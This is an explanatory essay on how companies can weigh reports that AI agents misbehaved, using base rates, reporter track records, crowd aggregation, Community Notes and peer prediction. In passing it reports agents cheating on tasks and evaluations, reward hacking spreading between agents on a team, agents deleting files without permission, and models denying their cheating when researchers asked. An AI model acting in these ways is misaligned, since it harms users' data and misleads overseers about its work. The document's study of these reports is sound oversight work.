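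A sincere reporter can also have a ratio close to 1. Someone who blames the agent whenever a file goes missing would complain whether or not the agent was responsible, so the complaint is hardly evidence. Details raise the ratio only if a mistaken or dishonest person would probably have got them wrong, such as the unpublished name of a damaged wiki page.

A report of a rare event can still be credible if false reports are also rare. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions and deletes something without permission in 100 of them, and half of the affected users complain. If one in 10,000 of the other sessions leads to a mistaken complaint, the company receives 50 true complaints and about 100 false ones. A complaint therefore raises the probability that the agent deleted something without permission in that session from one in 10,000 to one in three. If false complaints became 100 times more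 common, perhaps because software was writing them, only about one complaint in 200 would be true.

### Where the prior comes from

One possible source of priors is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. One test, which has scored 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the worst scores.

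The last column of the table treats each rate as the prior and adds one report with a ratio of 6.

| Model | Cheating rate in the test | Probability after one report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 91% |

The same report from the same person would therefore very probably be false about one model and very probably true about another. A prior should have this effect if the rates are right, but there are several reasons not to use these rates so directly.

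The base rates are imprecise. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. With a likelihood ratio of 6, that range alone means the final probability could be from 7% to 34%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An average can hide large differences between tasks. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would face a risk 25 times the published figure, while most other customers would face almost none.

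Cheating is also only one kind of misbehavior. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. People make similar complaints about coding agents. A rate that combines such cases and tampering with a test's scorer is a poor prior for either.

The same model can behave differently in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Anyone estimating a prior for an agent on a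 team would therefore need to know what its teammates had been doing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs (Ifeng, *最新安全评估报告*, 2026). The models did not always admit cheating when researchers asked, so an agent's denial should not much lower the probability that it misbehaved.

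Collections of complaints such as Reward Hacking in the Wild are no better as a source of priors, because they leave out the sessions that went well. The best prior would come from a developer that checked a random sample of real sessions similar to the one in the report. An outsider cannot do this, but can try a low prior and a high one, and need not settle on either if both lead to the same decision.

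### Track records

Frequent reporters leave a record of how many of their reports were confirmed. The raw percentage of confirmed reports is misleading when a reporter has made only a few, because one lucky guess would give a newcomer a perfect score.

The usual remedy is the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of an unknown share is. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). The recipient adds 1 to a for each confirmed report and 1 to b for each unconfirmed one.

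| Reporter | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Beta(2, 8) | 20% |
| 4 of 5 confirmed | Beta(6, 9) | 40% |
| 40 of 50 confirmed | Beta(42, 18) | 70% |

Starting everyone at Beta(2, 8) treats a newcomer as if they had already made ten reports and two had been right. This 20% starting estimate is slightly above the 15–16% of reports that curl's maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities in spring 2026. The size of the two numbers matters as much as their ratio. Beta(20, 80) also has a mean of 20%, but four confirmed reports out of five would raise it only to 23%, so a good newcomer would need years before their reports carried much weight.

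The share of a reporter's claims that are confirmed already reflects the base rate (how common the reported events are), so recipients can easily count the base rate twice. Suppose a recipient converts the 40% reporter's record to odds of 0.67, then multiplies by the prior odds of 0.25. This gives odds of 0.17, or a 14% probability, even though about 40% of this person's reports are right.

The correct approach is to compare the reporter with an ordinary one. This person's odds of 0.67 are about 2.7 times a newcomer's 0.25. If the company would put the missing-files report at 60% (odds of 1.5) coming from a newcomer, the same report from this person has odds of 4 (1.5 × 2.67), or 80%. This assumes that the person's earlier reports were similar and about as hard to get right.

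The estimate of a reporter's reliability also depends on how unconfirmed reports are counted, since a failed reproduction can be weak evidence that the reporter was wrong. If a person has four confirmed reports, one that the company disproved and ten that nobody could settle, counting the ten as failures gives Beta(6, 19), with a mean of 24%, while leaving them out gives a mean of 40%. Leaving them out is fairer, particularly if the company deleted the logs that would have settled them.

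A reporter could also send 20 true but trivial reports to build a good record, so that a damaging false one is believed. Separate scores for minor and serious reports would help, although few outsiders report serious incidents often enough to have a score for them.

### When to investigate

How a recipient should respond to a report depends on how serious the alleged misbehavior is, as well as how likely the report is to be true. A 10% chance that an agent is deleting customers' backups is worth an afternoon's work, but the same chance that an assistant misspelled a name is not.

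Let C be the cost of a needless inquiry and M the cost of missing a real incident. If the probability that the report is true is p, investigating wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and ignoring the report loses p × M. Investigating is the better choice when p × M is larger, which means when

p > C / (C + M).

If missing an incident is 19 times as bad as making a needless inquiry, an inquiry is justified when a report has at least a 5% chance of being true. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 inquiries would find nothing and the policy would still be right. A newcomer's report with a 20% chance of being true is well above it. So when the possible harm is serious, not knowing the reporter is rarely a good enough reason to do nothing.

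The report about GPT-6.2 Astra in the earlier table came out at 4.6%, just below the threshold. The rates are too imprecise to justify closing a case on that difference.

Different actions need different thresholds. The costs here are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Action | Cost if the report is false | Cost of not acting if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the matching logs | 1 | 99 | 1% |
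| Investigate | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Suspend the agent for every customer | 3 | 1 | 75% |

A recipient can save the logs on a stranger's word, investigate if the first details fit, and suspend the agent only when the evidence is good. Much weaker evidence would justify suspending a server that is attacking a hospital.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula counts. If an agent overwrites a club's wiki, the club bears most of the damage. A developer that counted only its own losses might put the loss from a missed incident at 1 instead of 19, which would raise its threshold from 5% to 50%. It could then follow the rule and still ignore most newcomers. Laws that fine companies for missed incidents, or make them pay for the damage, lower the threshold again.

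### Many reporters and no known answers

Judging reporters by their track records requires someone to establish which reports were true. In the late 1970s, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that works without this. It estimates the true answers and the reporters' error rates together, alternating between the two. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls their work seminal, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) notes that many researchers still use the method as a baseline.

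Suppose five people share a workspace with an AI agent. Six files are damaged, and each person says whether the agent damaged each one.

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | File 5 | File 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
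| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A simplified version of the method goes like this:

1. Take the majority's answers as a first guess.
2. Score each person against that guess. Ana and Ben match it on five files out of six, and the others on four.
3. Weight the votes by these scores. A person who is right five times out of six has odds of 5 to 1, and one who is right four times out of six has odds of 2 to 1. On file 6, "no" gets 5 × 5 = 25 and "yes" gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the answer changes to "no", with a probability of 76% (25 / 33). The other five answers stay the same.
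4. Score everyone again. Ana and Ben now match on all six files. Cleo, Dev and Eva match on three each, which is no better than tossing a coin, so their votes stop counting. The answers no longer change, and the calculation ends.

Two people outvoted three because they had agreed with the others' better answers on other questions. The full method carries probabilities from one round to the next instead of picking a winner in each, and it estimates how common "yes" is. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the result as a weighted vote.

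A perfect score on only six files is partly luck. The version used here gives each person a single reliability number, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the "one-coin model". A two-coin version measures separately how often a person misses real damage and how often they report damage that isn't there. It is more realistic but needs more data, because flexible versions often fit small tables too closely.

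Suppose Cleo, Dev and Eva are working together. They tell the truth about the first four files and lie about the last two, saying "no" for file 5 and "yes" for file 6. They are the majority on every file, so the first guess is whatever they say. Step 2 gives each of them a perfect score and gives Ana and Ben, who were right every time, four out of six. Repeating the steps leaves the wrong answers for files 5 and 6 in place.

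The mathematical guarantee for the method in *Snorkel* (2017) assumes that reporters err independently and are right more than half the time on average. The five people here meet the second condition, with a true average of 80%, but the method fails because the three liars' errors are not independent.

The guarantee also needs people who report on many of the same events. It limits the share of wrong answers to at most

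e^(−2np²(A − ½)²),

where n is the number of reporters, p is the chance that each of them comments on a given event, and A is their average accuracy. With 100 reporters who are 70% accurate, the limit is about 0.03% if everyone comments on everything. If each person comments on one event in ten, it is 92%, which is hardly a guarantee. Most outside reporters complain about an AI agent once, so there is little to compare.

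*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that simple majority voting generally handles wrong assumptions better. It would have failed here too, though, because the three people working together would have outvoted Ana and Ben. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes separating the adversaries first and reducing their answers to a single vote. Ana and Ben would then win by two to one, if somebody had correctly identified the three.

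### Agreement between opposing camps

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes collusion harder. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by staff of the company, then called Twitter. It predicts the rating that a person will give a note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

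rating = overall mean + rater's leaning to approve + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once, without being given the viewpoints in advance. It places people who rate notes alike near each other on a single scale, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two halves of that scale "camps". A note becomes public if its quality score is above about 0.40.

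When a note and a rater share a viewpoint, the last term is positive and accounts for the rater's approval, so the note gets little credit for it. The formula strengthens this effect by penalising high scores for quality five times as heavily as strong viewpoints. As an example with those penalties, suppose the camps sit at −0.5 and +0.5, and the overall mean and the raters' leanings add up to 0.3 for everyone.

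| Ratings | Simple average | Quality score | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps say "helpful" | 1.0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Only one camp votes, and all say "helpful" | 1.0 | 0.29 | No |
| One camp says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.5 | 0.17 | No |

The first two notes have the same perfect average, so a store using star ratings would have treated them alike. In this calculation, the second note fails because everyone who liked it came from one side, and ten times as many votes from that side would not change its score.

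Wojcik and colleagues tested the results on Twitter users. In one survey, notes selected by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes that had simply won a large majority. In a later survey, the figure for the formula's notes was about 26%. People who saw notes while using Twitter were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post.

Later evaluations disagree about how much notes limit the spread of false posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an average reduction of 62%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) says that one team first reported a 61% reduction but found no effect on engagement in a newer analysis.

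Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) finds that notes reduce engagement most when they appear soon after the post, which they seldom do. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an average delay of about 24 hours, although 99.3% of the misleading posts in the same data had a debunking reply within two hours. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) finds that a public correction did not noticeably change what the author posted afterwards.

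Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 became public. They also ran Community Notes' published software on simulated ratings, so that they knew which notes were helpful. When 2,000 simulated honest raters each rated every note, the software held back 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each note got as few ratings as in the real system, it held back more than 40%.

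The system also keeps track records of raters. The original design ignored people who matched the eventual verdict in fewer than 66% of their early ratings. In the simulations, this filter worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, they shifted the verdicts used to judge them, so the filter stopped removing these raters and no helpful note got through. The Dawid-Skene method failed against Cleo, Dev and Eva for a similar reason. Both methods check people against answers that the same people helped to produce.

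Attackers can also fake opposing camps. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a coordinated group could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each, at a cost of about $30 a note, nearly all of it for accounts. The estimate covers only the core formula, not X's other safeguards. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes. X has since added a defence that recalculates each score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result is very different. If each account had a 1% chance of selection, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts.

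Among reports about AI agents, this approach suits disputes that many people can judge, such as whether a public post describes an agent's conduct fairly. It would probably have coped well with the one-star campaign against the Trump app. It handles urgent complaints poorly, because a day's delay is too long if an agent is deleting files. It also works poorly when a victim has the only copy of a log, because there is no opposing camp to consult. The camps would need to match the division in the dispute. On X, the scale mostly captures political views, but people who argue about an agent may be divided between customers and critics of its maker.

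### Rewarding honest reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed another method, peer prediction, in 2005. It pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, so that honesty is profitable even though nobody can check the answers.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an update has made an agent unreliable. If it has, each user has a 60% chance of seeing a problem. If it has not, each user still has a 10% chance of thinking they saw one. A user who thinks they saw a problem should put the chance that the update made the agent unreliable at 60%, and the chance that another user will report a problem at 40% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). A user who saw nothing wrong should put the chance of another user reporting a problem at only 15%.

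Peer prediction turns each user's report into a forecast of another user's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. The forecast is a 40% chance that the other user reports a problem if the first user reported one, and 15% if not. One suitable payment is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the other user reports a problem and 0 if not. Paying users simply for matching each other would not work, because even a user who saw a problem thinks the other will probably report nothing, so "no problem" would be the safest answer.

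| What the user saw | Average payment for the truth | Average payment for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| No problem | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Honesty pays better in both cases, as long as the other users are honest. But if everyone agrees to always answer "no problem", each receives 0.98, more than the 0.85 that honest users earn on average. The company would then be paying people extra to hide the fault. Later versions of the method reduce this problem, usually by comparing people's answers across many questions.

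The payment formula also assumes that the company knows the 20%, 60% and 10% in advance, that all users see similar things, and that they care more about the payment than about the verdict. A competitor's employee might accept losing a few cents to damage a product. The method suits a panel of testers who all try the same update, but not the owner of a damaged wiki, who is the only witness and mostly wants the agent stopped.

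### The cost of a new account

Scores, votes and payments all lose their value if one person can easily pose as many people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who described it in 2002, argued that a system without a trusted authority to check identities can practically never rule it out.

In the missing-files example, the prior is 20% and each report has a ratio of 6. If one person opened three accounts and filed a report from each, a company that counted them as three witnesses would raise the odds to 54 (0.25 × 6 × 6 × 6), a probability of 98%. The probability should still be 60%, because all three reports come from one witness.

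Free accounts also let reporters escape bad reputations. A reporter whose first ten claims all prove false falls to Beta(2, 18), a mean of 10%, but can return to 20% by opening a new account. The company could remove this advantage by starting all newcomers at 10% or lower, but it would then give honest newcomers' reports less weight because of other people's false claims.

Making accounts more expensive helps only up to a point. X requires raters to verify a phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs an attacker about $3 a month per account. A company that wanted to hurt a rival could easily afford ten accounts at that price. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter identity checks would also exclude honest contributors.

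It works better to base a report's weight on things that a person cannot multiply by opening new accounts. A server log submitted by a hundred accounts is still one log. A recipient can treat reports from new accounts as a single report until evidence, such as session records from different customers, shows that they are independent. The recipient can also offer a confidential identity check to people who have no records but can prove that they are separate people.

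### When the score silences people

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for the wrong done to a speaker when prejudice makes a listener believe them less than they deserve. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts although the evidence shows he is telling the truth.

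Giving every newcomer a low starting score is not testimonial injustice in this sense, because it involves no prejudice about who they are. But a scoring system can produce much the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose two groups of users are equally honest, and 80% of each group's reports are true. The company can confirm 90% of the true reports from the first group, engineers who keep logs, but 30% of those from the second, people who run small shops and keep no logs.

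After ten reports each, the average engineer has 7.2 confirmed and the average shopkeeper 2.4. Starting from a Beta(2, 8) prior, the engineer's mean rises to 46% and the shopkeeper's to 22%. The company would then believe engineers about twice as much as shopkeepers, even though both are equally honest. It might investigate fewer of the shopkeepers' reports and so confirm fewer, which would lower their scores again. This would be unfair to the shopkeepers, and the company would also miss whatever its agents were doing to small shops.

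One reply is to weigh the evidence before the person. Suppose a report contains a detail, such as the unpublished name of a damaged page, that is 100 times more likely to appear if the report is true than if it is false. If the report would have a 20% chance of being true without the detail because it comes from a newcomer, the detail raises that to 96%, while a reporter whose record puts the chance at 40% would rise to 98.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to less than three, so the recipient gains almost nothing by asking who the reporter is.

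This reply works for the wiki's administrator, who has a server log, but it helps the shopkeeper much less, because the shopkeeper lacks evidence. With no supporting detail, the two reporters stay at 20% and 40%, and reputation alone determines how much weight each report gets. Judging the evidence also leaves room for prejudice. A reader may find a screenshot less convincing when the English around it is clumsy, and a language model can now make anyone's invented report sound fluent and technical.

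A developer can often supply the missing evidence by searching its own session records. If the developer has deleted those records, it should not lower the shopkeeper's score for failing to prove the claim.

Reputation is also less harmful if it only affects the order in which staff read reports, as trusted-flagger status is supposed to. But a report at the bottom of a long queue may wait until the logs are gone. Saving the relevant logs as soon as a report arrives would prevent this, and it takes very little evidence to justify.

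A company that can't investigate every report can estimate what it is missing by investigating a random sample of the reports it scored lowest. If it investigates 50 of them and finds that five are true, then about 10% of the low-scoring reports are probably true. If the company's policy is to investigate any report with at least a 5% chance of being true, it should have been investigating these too.
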